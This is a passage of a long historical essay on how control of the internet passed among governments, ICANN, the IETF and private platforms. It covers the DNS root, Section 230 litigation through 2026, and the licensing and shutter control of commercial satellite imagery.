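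Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser in charge, gave a different reason at a London conference in January 1998. When someone asked why the ITU should not take over Postel's work, he answered that the internet moves too fast for governments (Bradner, 2016, *IANA Important, but not for what they do*). An American official was using the technologists' complaint about slow governments to exclude other governments, although the engineers had been willing to involve two UN agencies.

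### Postel redirects the root servers

On 28 January 1998, two days before the Commerce Department published a draft of its plan, Postel emailed operators of root servers that neither Network Solutions nor the government ran. He asked them to copy the root from his machine in California instead of the "A" server. The two files were identical, so users noticed nothing. But if Postel had edited his copy, the operators who switched would have published his changes. Tech Monitor reported at the time that five of the 12 other servers had switched. *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012), a Wired article republished by the Internet Hall of Fame, puts the number at eight.

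Magaziner heard about it at the London conference and told Bradner, who was there presenting Postel's ideas, to get a message to Postel "NOW". Magaziner later said he had warned Postel of possible criminal charges, though it is unclear which law would have applied. On 3 February Postel told the operators to switch back. In public Magaziner was gentler, saying that Postel had been within his rights but that he didn't expect it to happen again.

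Postel told the press that he had been testing whether the root could move smoothly to a new organisation. Joe Touch, a former colleague, remembers the aim as showing that moving it was simple and depended on trust. Carpenter remembers it the same way and says Postel was not inclined to power plays.

In *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, Simon (2002) disagrees, having interviewed several of the people involved. Postel's first email described "a small step" towards a time when his office would edit and publish the root itself, and did not mention a test. Magaziner told Simon that Postel had suggested the word "test" during their telephone call, to save face.

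Others think Postel was protecting himself against Network Solutions. John Gilmore, an EFF co-founder, sat on the Internet Society's board with Postel and belonged to the group that would have run the seven new endings. He says Postel feared that the company would refuse to load those endings onto the "A" server, and wanted a way around it. Crocker also recalled a fear that the company would "go rogue".

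The email of 28 January is the best evidence, because Postel wrote it before anyone had objected. It supports Simon's view that Postel meant to bring the root under his own office. Gilmore's explanation is compatible with that, since Postel would have needed the root to add endings against the company's wishes. But Gilmore had a stake in the plan and was writing 27 years later.

The operators who switched did so voluntarily, because they trusted Postel. But Postel worked for a university on a federal contract, and he backed down after one angry call from the White House.

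### A private body at the government's request

The White Paper of June 1998 invited people with a stake in the internet to form a private non-profit corporation that would take over the coordination of names, numbers and protocol settings. It specified that the corporation should have its headquarters in the United States, a board drawn from around the world, and no government officials as directors. Officials expected the government to withdraw by September 2000. Postel's office announced its support within three weeks (IANA, 1998). The White Paper had no legal force, and Congress had not authorised the change by law.

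Five groups proposed designs, and the Commerce Department chose the one by Postel and his lawyer, Joe Sims, who had drafted the bylaws largely in private. Their corporation was called the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, or ICANN. Postel was to be its chief technical officer, but he died on 16 October 1998, two weeks after submitting the proposal. The board held its first meeting in private ten days after his death. Network Solutions resisted ICANN's authority until September 1999, when a settlement left the company in charge of the .com registry.

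Government policy explains this outcome better than the engineers' distrust does. In 1995 Postel and the heads of the IAB and the Internet Society proposed moving the main domain endings under the society, but they failed. The US government achieved a similar transfer three years later and wrote most of the terms. Commercial interests, especially those of trademark owners and Network Solutions, shaped the details. Anyone could copy the root file, but this mattered very little. Several companies ran rival roots with extra endings, but few people used them, because a name is only useful if other people's computers look it up in the same place.

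### Elections, and the end of elections

Many engineers and activists wanted to know who would hold the new corporation, ICANN, to account. In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in these arguments, says the Commerce Department sided with those who wanted elected directors. The department approved ICANN on condition that the corporation create a membership with some role in choosing the board.

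ICANN delayed the vote and cut the number of elected seats. In October 2000 about 34,000 people voted online for five of the 19 directors. The winners included two outspoken critics, Karl Auerbach, an American engineer, and Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Mueller says the rest of the board kept the critics out of its decisions. Auerbach had to sue to inspect the corporation's records, and he won in 2002, the same year ICANN abolished the public elections. A nominating committee now picks half the directors. Defenders argued that an organised group could easily capture an election in which so few of the world's internet users voted. That was a fair worry, but the new system removed the only directors whom ordinary users could vote out.

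The American government kept the right to approve changes to the root well past 2000. In 2005 ICANN was about to approve .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites, when the Commerce Department asked it to wait because thousands of Americans had complained. ICANN rejected .xxx in 2007. In 2010 an independent panel found that ICANN had broken its own rules, and ICANN approved the ending in 2011. Other governments took the case as evidence that Washington could influence what went into a supposedly private root.

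### Refusing to design for wiretaps

The IETF had more freedom than ICANN because it needed no government's approval for a standard. In August 1996, while the Clinton administration was promoting key recovery, the IAB and the IETF's steering group published a statement against key escrow, export limits and caps on key length. They argued that these policies would make the internet less secure for legitimate users. They numbered the statement RFC 1984, after George Orwell's novel.

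In 1999, telephone companies were moving calls onto the internet, and American law required them to make their networks easy to tap. Members of a working group asked whether the IETF should build support for wiretapping into its protocols. After weeks of debate by email and a session in Washington that November, the leadership published RFC 2804 in May 2000, which said the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards.

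The engineers' reasons were mostly practical. Laws differed between countries, and a way in for the police would add complexity and might let others in too. The engineers explicitly declined to say whether wiretapping was right or wrong. A later case in Greece supported critics of wiretap systems. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the interception features of Vodafone's network there to tap more than 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

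But RFC 2804 did not stop companies from building wiretapping systems. It encouraged them to publish their designs so that others could look for flaws, and Cisco, which sold equipment to telephone companies, published its design in 2004. A European standards body also wrote wiretapping standards. The IETF could refuse to endorse or work on such standards, but carriers still had to obey the law.

After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, the IETF published RFC 7258 in May 2014. In it, Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig classed "pervasive monitoring" as a technical attack that designers should try to make harder. They applied this to companies and criminals as well as governments, because a protocol has no way to distinguish well-meaning eavesdroppers from others.

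Businesses soon tested that principle. In 2016 a banking group asked the IETF to keep an older feature in the next version of the protocol that secures web traffic, because banks used it to decrypt and inspect traffic inside their own networks. The working group refused, and the European standards body published a variant for such users in 2018. The refusal is better evidence of principle than most of what technologists said about governments, because many of the engineers worked for companies that had these banks as large customers.

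### The end of American oversight

ICANN's tie to Washington had become a diplomatic problem. At an ITU conference in Dubai in December 2012, governments that wanted more say over the internet asked why a supposedly private body answered to the United States. Fifty-five countries, including the United States, refused to sign the resulting treaty. In October 2013 the leaders of ICANN, the IETF and other technical organisations called for ICANN to become more global, citing surveillance among their reasons.

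Mueller thinks the Dubai conference persuaded the administration to give up its role and that Snowden's disclosures added pressure. Huston gives the disclosures more weight. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would hand over its role but ruled out any plan that gave the role to a government or an intergovernmental organisation. It also insisted on stronger accountability, because many people did not trust ICANN on its own.

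Senator Ted Cruz and others warned that the change would give Russia and China power over the internet, and four states sued to prevent it. A federal judge declined to intervene, and the main contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. New bylaws gave several powers to an "empowered community" made up of five groups, which represent domain businesses and other users of generic names, country registries, address registries, individual internet users and governments. According to Bradner, they can:

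- reject ICANN's budgets, strategic plans and ordinary bylaw changes;
- veto changes to its most important bylaws;
- remove a director or recall the whole board;
- start an independent review whose ruling courts can enforce;
- inspect and investigate records.

These powers are real but hard to use. The groups must go through several rounds of consultation before using them, and recalling the board, which they have never done, takes the support of four of the five. Mueller nonetheless considers the transition a major achievement because it produced a global institution independent of states, and he credits the American government with insisting on the reforms.

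Washington has also kept one form of control. The Commerce Department still limits the price of .com names through an agreement that grew out of the NSF's original deal with Network Solutions, which Verisign bought in 2000.

### Who ICANN answers to

The best argument for the model is that the DNS has kept working as one system while governments have quarrelled over much else. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked ICANN to revoke .ru and other Russian endings. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working and it could not take sides. A body under American control would have found that harder to say, and others would have been less likely to believe it. Even Bradner, who says people too often saw ICANN as "secretive & capricious", reports that most leaders of the technical organisations preferred it to any foreseeable alternative.

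Critics reply that ICANN answers mainly to the businesses it oversees. Nearly all its income comes from fees on domain names. Mueller, who supports the model, concedes that taking part requires time and money, so specialists and companies with a financial interest are overrepresented. The industry has also profited from the arrangement. Verisign made an operating profit of about $1.06 billion in 2024 on revenue of $1.56 billion, mostly from .com and .net.

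The attempted sale of .org is the critics' best example. In June 2019 ICANN removed the price cap on .org names, which many charities use, although nearly all the public comments had opposed this. That November the Internet Society agreed to sell the non-profit company that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities protested that they would face higher prices and had no alternative. The sale needed ICANN's consent, and ICANN seemed undecided until April 2020, when California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits, urged it to refuse. The board refused two weeks later, citing the $360 million of debt that the deal would put on the registry. The community's new powers played no direct part in the decision. In 2022 a review panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws by not being open enough when it removed the price cap, but the panel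 did not restore the cap.

Fraud is a more common harm. Criminals register names that resemble those of banks or delivery firms and use them to steal passwords. Since April 2024 ICANN's contracts have required registries and registrars to stop or disrupt such abuse when they have good evidence of it. The requirement took effect only after the companies voted for it. In the first six months ICANN opened 192 investigations, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 names. Interisle, a consultancy, found that criminals had used 8.6 million domain names in the year to August 2024, up 81% on the year before. These figures suggest that ICANN's enforcement reaches a tiny part of the problem, though they don't measure how often the rule fails, because companies suspend many names without ICANN's involvement.

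Interisle also found that newer domain endings accounted for about 11% of the market but 37% of the names used in cybercrime. ICANN created most of those endings after 2012, when it charged applicants $185,000 each. A victim of fraud can complain to the registrar or to ICANN, but ICANN's contracts do not entitle the victim to compensation from either.

Governments had another chance to change this arrangement in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly completed a twenty-year review of its policies on the internet. It endorsed the existing mixture of companies, engineers, civil society and governments, and made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN conference, permanent. The forum cannot issue binding decisions, so ICANN kept control of the root and the IETF continued to set its own standards. Mueller had told Hendrix in May that the UN would stay irrelevant unless powerful states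 chose to regulate through it, and that they distrusted one another too much to do so.

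## 1996 to 2026: how control of online speech passed to private platforms

ICANN can decide which company runs .org, but it doesn't control what people write on .org websites. Congress tried to regulate online speech with the Communications Decency Act, which James Exon, a Democratic senator from Nebraska, proposed in 1995 to keep pornography away from children. The Act made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to someone under 18 over a computer network, or to display "patently offensive" material where a child could see it. Offenders could get up to two years in prison. President Clinton signed the Act on 8 February 1996 as part of a much larger law on telephone and cable companies.

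Civil-liberties groups objected that "indecent" could cover novels, sex education or a swear word in a discussion group. Most website owners had no reliable way to keep children out, so their safest course was to remove anything unsuitable for children. Only five senators opposed the final law. After Clinton signed it, thousands of website owners turned their pages black for 48 hours in protest.

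### Barlow's declaration

Barlow (1996) responded to the law from Davos, Switzerland, with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. In the email that carried it, he mostly criticized the competence of the people who passed the law, saying they "haven't the slightest idea who we are". The Declaration itself went further and denied that governments had any moral right to rule online. It spread quickly, but Barlow was a lyricist and former rancher (Quartz, *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace*), so it is weak evidence of what the internet's engineers believed.

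His argument had four parts. Governments get their powers from the consent of the governed, and internet users had given none. Cyberspace lay outside every country's borders. Governments had no means of enforcement that users had "true reason to fear", because people online had no bodies to coerce. Users would deal with real wrongs themselves, guided by ethics, enlightened self-interest and the Golden Rule.

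Barlow's argument about consent would also count against nearly every government, because hardly anyone has expressly consented to one. That includes the American government, whose Constitution he accused Congress of repudiating. He accepted that governments would go on ruling people's bodies, but people use their bodies to write online. Someone libelled online by a stranger had not consented to the users' "unwritten codes" either.

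Barlow had a better point about borders, since people in countries with conflicting laws can read the same web page. But courts found ways to apply national law. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo, an American company, to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Experts told the court that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of French visitors from their internet addresses. Yahoo fought the order in American courts, but in early 2001 it banned most such items from its auctions.

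He also predicted that national "guard posts" on the internet would work only for a short time. Three decades later, China still blocks Google, Facebook and many other foreign services. Democratic governments have seldom needed to pursue individual users, because they could give orders to companies with offices and bank accounts. A banned text may still be available somewhere online, but most people see only what the large services carry.

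Users had already tried governing themselves at LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world hosted at a Xerox laboratory in California. Its programmers announced in 1992 that they would leave social disputes to the players. The next year, one player used a program to describe other players' characters suffering sexual assaults. The players had no agreed way to punish him, and a programmer eventually decided on his own to delete the player's account. LambdaMOO then adopted petitions and votes, but in May 1996, three months after Barlow's Declaration, the programmers took back control of social decisions. Wikipedia is better evidence for Barlow's view, because volunteers write and enforce most of its rules, but it has still needed administrators, an arbitration committee and a foundation that owns the servers and can ban people.

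### Two lawsuits and a legal shield

The law Barlow attacked also contained a section he did not mention, which did much more to shape online speech. It was a response to two libel cases in New York.

American law treats a newspaper as the publisher of everything it prints, including readers' letters. A newsagent is normally liable for a libel only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the paper contained. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service, like a newsagent after a columnist on one of its forums posted defamatory comments about a competitor. CompuServe did not review posts before they appeared, as the EFF explains.

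In 1995 a state court treated the online service Prodigy like a newspaper, as the publisher of its users' posts, after an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*, the judge stressed that Prodigy exercised editorial control. It screened posts with software, and "Board Leaders" removed those that broke its guidelines. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all, because removing some bad posts could make a company liable for any it missed.

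Chris Cox, a Republican congressman from California, called the Prodigy ruling "backward". He and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, wrote what became Section 230, and the House approved it by 420 to 4 in August 1995. The first of its two main clauses bars courts from treating an online service or its users as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The second protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable" (Brannon and Holmes, *Section 230*, 2024).

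Suppose Alice falsely posts on a forum that Bob's restaurant poisoned her. Bob can sue Alice, but he generally cannot sue the forum for leaving the post up. He could sue the forum if its own staff had written the accusation. If the forum deletes the post, Alice will usually lose a suit over the deletion, because courts have applied the first clause to removals too. The immunity doesn't cover federal crimes, copyright or, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking.

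Cox and Wyden wanted to leave the protection of children to parents, who could use filtering software, and to companies competing for their business. Wyden said the Senate's approach, by contrast, put the government "rather than the private sector" in charge of defining indecency. Cox told the House he did not want a "Federal Computer Commission" with an army of bureaucrats. Legislators who doubted the government's competence thus gave private companies more freedom than any manifesto could have.

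### What the Supreme Court struck down

In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the bans on indecent messages and patently offensive displays in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, because they suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. The justices relied on a lower court's finding that most people who published online had no affordable way to check their readers' ages. The decision left in place the ban on obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect, and Section 230, which nobody had challenged.

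Engineers helped the case mainly by supplying evidence. Scott Bradner, the IETF veteran who later carried Magaziner's message to Postel, testified about how the network worked. Activists deserve more of the credit, since the American Civil Liberties Union and the EFF were among the plaintiffs, but so were librarians, America Online (AOL), Microsoft, Apple and other companies.

Two congressmen proposed Section 230 as an alternative to Exon's bill, and online companies lobbied for it. Some civil-liberties advocates helped, but activists had less influence on it, and Barlow had almost none. The transfer of control fits the explanation that governments gave it away as a matter of policy, and that commercial interest was a strong second cause.

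### A few companies make the rules

Barlow expected governance to emerge from many communities. For a while, thousands of small forums and blogs had their own rules. Then users gathered on a few large services, partly to be where their friends were. Karpf told Hendrix that the main companies of 2012 still dominated in 2022, with TikTok the only addition, and that Facebook bought competitors instead of losing to them.

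From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of users took part. In December 2012 it proposed to end these votes. About 670,000 people voted and 88% opposed the proposal, but Facebook had a billion users, so a binding result required some 300 million voters. Facebook ended the votes, ten years after ICANN had ended its own public elections.

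The owners have since changed the rules with little warning. Facebook and Twitter suspended President Donald Trump in January 2021 after his supporters attacked the Capitol. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed much of its staff and restored many banned accounts, including Trump's. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. Later that month it agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension. Meta had good legal arguments against the suit, so the payment suggests that private control offers limited protection against a government the company wants to please.

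### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, as an outside check on its decisions about posts. Meta funds the board through a trust so that the company cannot simply withhold members' salaries after an unwelcome ruling. The members include academics, journalists and former politicians.

A user who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post can appeal to the Oversight Board after exhausting the company's own appeals. If the board accepts the case, Meta must follow its decision on that post unless doing so would break the law. Meta must respond publicly to the board's advice on general policy but does not have to follow it. The board cannot award compensation, redesign Instagram, or order changes to the software that chooses what people see.

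The board has sometimes embarrassed Meta. In 2021 it upheld the suspension of Trump's account but objected that Meta had no rule allowing indefinite suspensions, and Meta then set a two-year term. In April 2025 it criticised Meta for announcing January's changes "hastily", but Meta did not reverse them. The board also decides very few of the cases users bring to it. In 2023 it received roughly 400,000 appeals and decided about fifty cases.

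### People without a remedy

Courts adopted a broad reading of Section 230 early on. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that mocked the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing. The advertisements told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who knew nothing about them. Zeran received death threats, and at one point abusive calls came about every two minutes. AOL removed the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled against him, holding that Section 230 barred lawsuits over a service's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish or withdraw a post. The judges feared that services would delete whatever anyone complained about if a complaint could make them liable. Zeran could still sue whoever wrote the advertisements, but he never found out who that was.

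Matthew Herrick knew that his former boyfriend had made fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app, and used them to send more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about 100 times. Federal courts rejected his main claims in 2018 and 2019, largely because of Section 230.

Refugees from Myanmar's Rohingya minority blamed Facebook for helping to spread the hatred behind the mass killings of 2017. To avoid Section 230, they asked an American court to apply Myanmar's law, which has no equivalent shield. The Ninth Circuit refused in 2026, though its judges criticised how Section 230 had come to work, according to *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, a hostile commentary on the ruling.

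### The case for the shield

Defenders of Section 230 say it is valuable mainly because it ends weak cases quickly. Without early dismissal, they argue, a small forum could win a libel suit after two years and still be bankrupt, so it would delete any post that drew a threatening letter. In 2008 Alex Kozinski, a Ninth Circuit judge, warned of websites facing "death by ten thousand duck-bites". The case he was ruling on partly supports his warning. The court held that Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, could not use Section 230 to defend questions it had written about users' sex and sexual orientation. The company spent four more years in litigation before the same court decided that it had not broken housing law.

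The exception for sex trafficking tested both sides' arguments. Within days of Congress passing it in March 2018, Craigslist closed its American personal advertisements, nearly all of them lawful, and said it could not take the legal risk. By 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had found only one prosecution under the law's new criminal offence. There is similar evidence from copyright law. Since 1998 American services have had to remove material after a valid copyright complaint or lose their legal protection. A 2016 study of a large sample of complaints found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity.

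That is good evidence that companies respond to liability by deleting lawful speech, but it does not show that a court must treat Herrick's hundredth complaint like an anonymous letter about a bad review. If Congress repealed Section 230, the First Amendment would still protect many decisions about what to publish, though Brannon and Holmes think it would probably offer less protection than Section 230 does.

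### From posts to product design

To get around Section 230, lawyers began suing companies over how they designed their products instead of what users posted. An early success came in 2021, in a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Three young men had died after their car reached 123 miles an hour, and their parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case continue because the claim did not depend on anything a user had published.

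In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied the same idea to addiction. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old whom the court called K.G.M., said she had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors found that YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation" and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. They reached the same conclusion about Meta. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $6 million and made Meta responsible for 70% of it. A day earlier, according to The Independent's *Meta and YouTube found liable on all counts in landmark trial* (2026), a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer-protection laws.

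Meta replied that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, so Section 230 should protect it (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) makes a similar objection, that the lawyers had relabelled editorial decisions as "product design defects". This is fair for endless scrolling, since people keep scrolling because of the content. It works less well for notifications during school or at night, which a company can stop without judging any post.

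Whether social media caused the harm is also disputed. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though the committee thought some uses could harm some adolescents. A jury can decide one young woman's case without settling whether social media affects adolescents' health in general.

The companies suffered a larger defeat on 10 August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit" (quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026). A company that loses its Section 230 argument before trial therefore generally has to finish the case before it can appeal. More than 3,000 federal suits could go ahead, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026).

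Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, said this removed the part of the law that mattered. He cited Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar who wrote a history of Section 230. Kosseff says the House's first version of the law was meant to stop the Federal Communications Commission from regulating the internet, and that negotiators later added the words "no cause of action may be brought" specifically to block lawsuits. The court treated those words as an extra precaution. Kosseff's reading seems more natural, since a suit that nobody may bring should not reach trial.

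On 26 August Meta agreed to settle with most of the states, a week into a trial over claims that it had deliberately designed features to addict children and had hidden the danger. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, had testified that the company put profits ahead of safety, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the terms, which needed a court's approval. For users under 18, Meta would:

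- set a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent could lift;
- block use between midnight and 6am by default;
- hide the number of likes on posts;
- answer 90% of reports of harmful content within six hours;
- offer a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts.

The daily limit would fall to one hour if other platforms accepted similar terms. An independent auditor would check Meta's compliance and could take concerns to the attorneys general. This would give outsiders more power over Instagram's design than the Oversight Board has ever had. Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years, but that averages at most $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

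The settlement left open the suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Some of those suits end out of court. In July, a Florida teenager who had already settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap dropped his case against Meta days before trial (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). In late October, Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) reported that another trial, against Meta and Snap, was only the second with individual plaintiffs.

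### Legislators return

Congress has been more willing to require removals than to repeal Section 230. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a victim complains to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-made fakes. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages, which had become far more practical since *Reno*.

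Broader bills have stalled over how much to demand of platforms. The House passed a package on children's safety in 2026, but several senators called it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers disagree about a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against particular harms (Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026)). Joe Mullin of the EFF wrote in Techdirt that the House package would push services to check every user's age and would let the government direct their moderation policies. Fight for the Future's campaign page *Bad Internet Bills* urges people to oppose bills that would end Section 230, partly because, it argues, they would give Trump more power to censor.

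European governments have chosen the kind of regulator that Cox wanted to avoid. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission imposed the first fine under the act, €120 million, on Musk's company X. It objected to the design of X's paid blue ticks, its poor advertising records and its refusal to give researchers data. It did not order X to remove any opinions. The American government called the European rules censorship and barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind them, from entering the United States. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design also broke the law.

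Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Since July 2025 it has required sites with pornography and some other services to check users' ages. Proton, which sells software that can make a user appear to be in another country, said British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% as the rule took effect. As Section 230's defenders would have predicted, some small forums, including one for hamster owners, announced they would close because they could not handle the legal burden.

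Ofcom, the British regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay. It had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that British officials had no authority over an American company with no operations in Britain. Barlow's claim about borders is most plausible for a company like 4chan, but Ofcom can still ask a British court to order internet providers to block the site.

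## 1984 to 2026: private satellites, government licences and the power to withhold images

An American company needs a federal licence to photograph the Earth from orbit. Congress set up this licensing in 1984 as part of an attempt to get the government out of selling satellite images. Companies have since sold pictures that embarrassed many governments, including their own. In 2026 the two best-known American suppliers limited public access to images of a war the United States was fighting.

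### How much of the ground fits in a pixel

A satellite image is a grid of square pixels, and its ground resolution is the width on the ground of one pixel. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres. Dividing that by the area of a pixel gives the number of pixels on the car:

| Ground resolution | Area of one pixel | Pixels on the car | A satellite with about this resolution |
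|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 900 square metres | 0.009 | Landsat 5 (1984) |
| 10 metres | 100 square metres | 0.08 | SPOT 1 (1986) |
| 1 metre | 1 square metre | 8 | Ikonos (1999) |
| 0.3 metres | 0.09 square metres | 90 | WorldView-3 (2014) |

In a satellite image with pixels 10 metres wide, a car can't be made out because the pixel containing it is mostly road. At 1 metre, the car covers eight pixels, enough to show that something the size of a vehicle is there. At 0.3 metres, an analyst can usually tell a car from a lorry. Halving the width of the pixels puts four times as many on the car, so a small change in a licence's resolution limit can make a large difference to what an image shows.

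The time between pictures matters too. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (January 2002) notes that satellites like Landsat took several days to return to the same place. Planet Labs, a Californian company with a large fleet of small satellites, now photographs nearly all the world's land every day at a resolution of 3 to 4 metres. Those images can show the day a large building collapsed, and a sharper image may then show what hit it.

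### Landsat goes on sale

NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972 to survey crops, forests and minerals. In 1979 President Carter's administration made it policy to eventually hand civilian imaging satellites to private companies. President Reagan's administration, which doubted that government could run a technology well, wanted to move faster and sell the weather satellites too, but Congress refused to allow the sale of the weather satellites.

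The Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984 set the terms for transferring Landsat to private operation, although studies had found no ready market for its images. The following year EOSAT, a joint venture of the aerospace companies Hughes and RCA, took over sales, and the government promised it money for two new satellites. The price of an image rose from about $650 to as much as $4,400, and many university researchers stopped buying. The government was slow to pay the subsidy and then cut it. In 1989 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce Department agency in charge of Landsat, ran out of operating money and told EOSAT to prepare to switch off both working satellites. Vice President Dan Quayle's space council helped find the money to keep them running.

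France launched a competitor to Landsat, SPOT 1, in 1986. Its black-and-white images had a resolution of 10 metres, against Landsat's 30. A company sold them around the world, but the French state had paid for most of the satellite. News organisations bought SPOT and Landsat pictures of the Chernobyl nuclear accident that spring, and both systems supplied images of military interest during the 1991 Gulf War.

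The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 abandoned the privatisation of Landsat and returned it to government control, but made it easier for companies to launch their own satellites. Its sponsor was Congressman George Brown, who later tried to make Clipper's key holders liable for wilful disclosures. Under the 1984 law, an operator had to offer its images to every customer on the same terms, so it could not sell exclusive images. The 1992 Act dropped that rule for privately funded systems and gave the Commerce Department 120 days to decide on a licence application. Licence holders had to operate in a way that preserved national security and offer any government the images of its own territory on reasonable terms.

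### Shutter control

In January 1993 the Commerce Department licensed WorldView Imaging, a Californian start-up, to sell images with a resolution of 3 metres. Lockheed, which had long experience with spy satellites, then applied to sell 1-metre images, and defence and intelligence officials hesitated. The companies argued that a refusal would give the market to foreign competitors, because Russia had begun selling 2-metre pictures from its own spy satellites.

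President Clinton settled the matter in March 1994 with Presidential Decision Directive 23, which allowed such licences on several conditions. A company had to:

- keep a record of what it had ordered its satellites to photograph over the past year, and let officials see it;
- send its data down in a form the government could use;
- tell officials about significant agreements with foreign customers;
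- limit the taking or selling of images when the Secretary of Commerce ordered it.

The last condition became known as shutter control. The Secretary of Defense would decide when national security was at risk, and the Secretary of State would do the same for foreign policy and treaty obligations. Cabinet members who disagreed could appeal to the president, and the directive gave judges no part in the decision.

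The same administration was willing to let companies sell spy-quality pictures abroad even though it was fighting to restrict exports of strong encryption. Nobody can recall a program once it has been copied overseas. Satellite companies are easier to control because they need their licences and ground stations for years, and officials can find them whenever they want a picture withheld.

Space Imaging, which Lockheed had helped found, lost its first Ikonos satellite in a failed launch and launched a second in September 1999. The second satellite took black-and-white images at a resolution of 0.82 metres and colour images at 4 metres. In late 2000 officials also licensed half-metre systems, on condition that the companies hold back the sharpest images for 24 hours.

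### What the companies wanted from the government

The founders of these companies had little in common with the cypherpunks. Walter Scott, who co-founded WorldView, had worked on missile defence at Lawrence Livermore, a government nuclear weapons laboratory. Jeffrey Harris, a president of Space Imaging, had run the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds America's spy satellites. People like them had spent their careers on government projects, and they hoped to have the government as a customer. They did complain that licensing was slow and unpredictable, but they were doubting the government's competence, and quicker decisions would have satisfied them.

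The main conflict in *A Political History of U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing, 1984-2007* (Thompson, 2007) is between officials worried about security and people who wanted more openness. Thompson thinks gaps in knowledge about the technology, the market and the law widened their disagreement. This gives some support to the companies' complaint, although regulators may understand a technology well and still refuse a licence.

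Planet's founders were closer to the idealists of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Will Marshall, Robbie Schingler and Chris Boshuizen had worked at NASA, and in 2010 they started a company to build satellites much smaller and cheaper than the agency's. They called the satellites Doves. Marshall told a TED audience in 2014 that he wanted everyone to have access to the images. But Planet also sold to armies and intelligence agencies and came to depend on them for a large part of its income.

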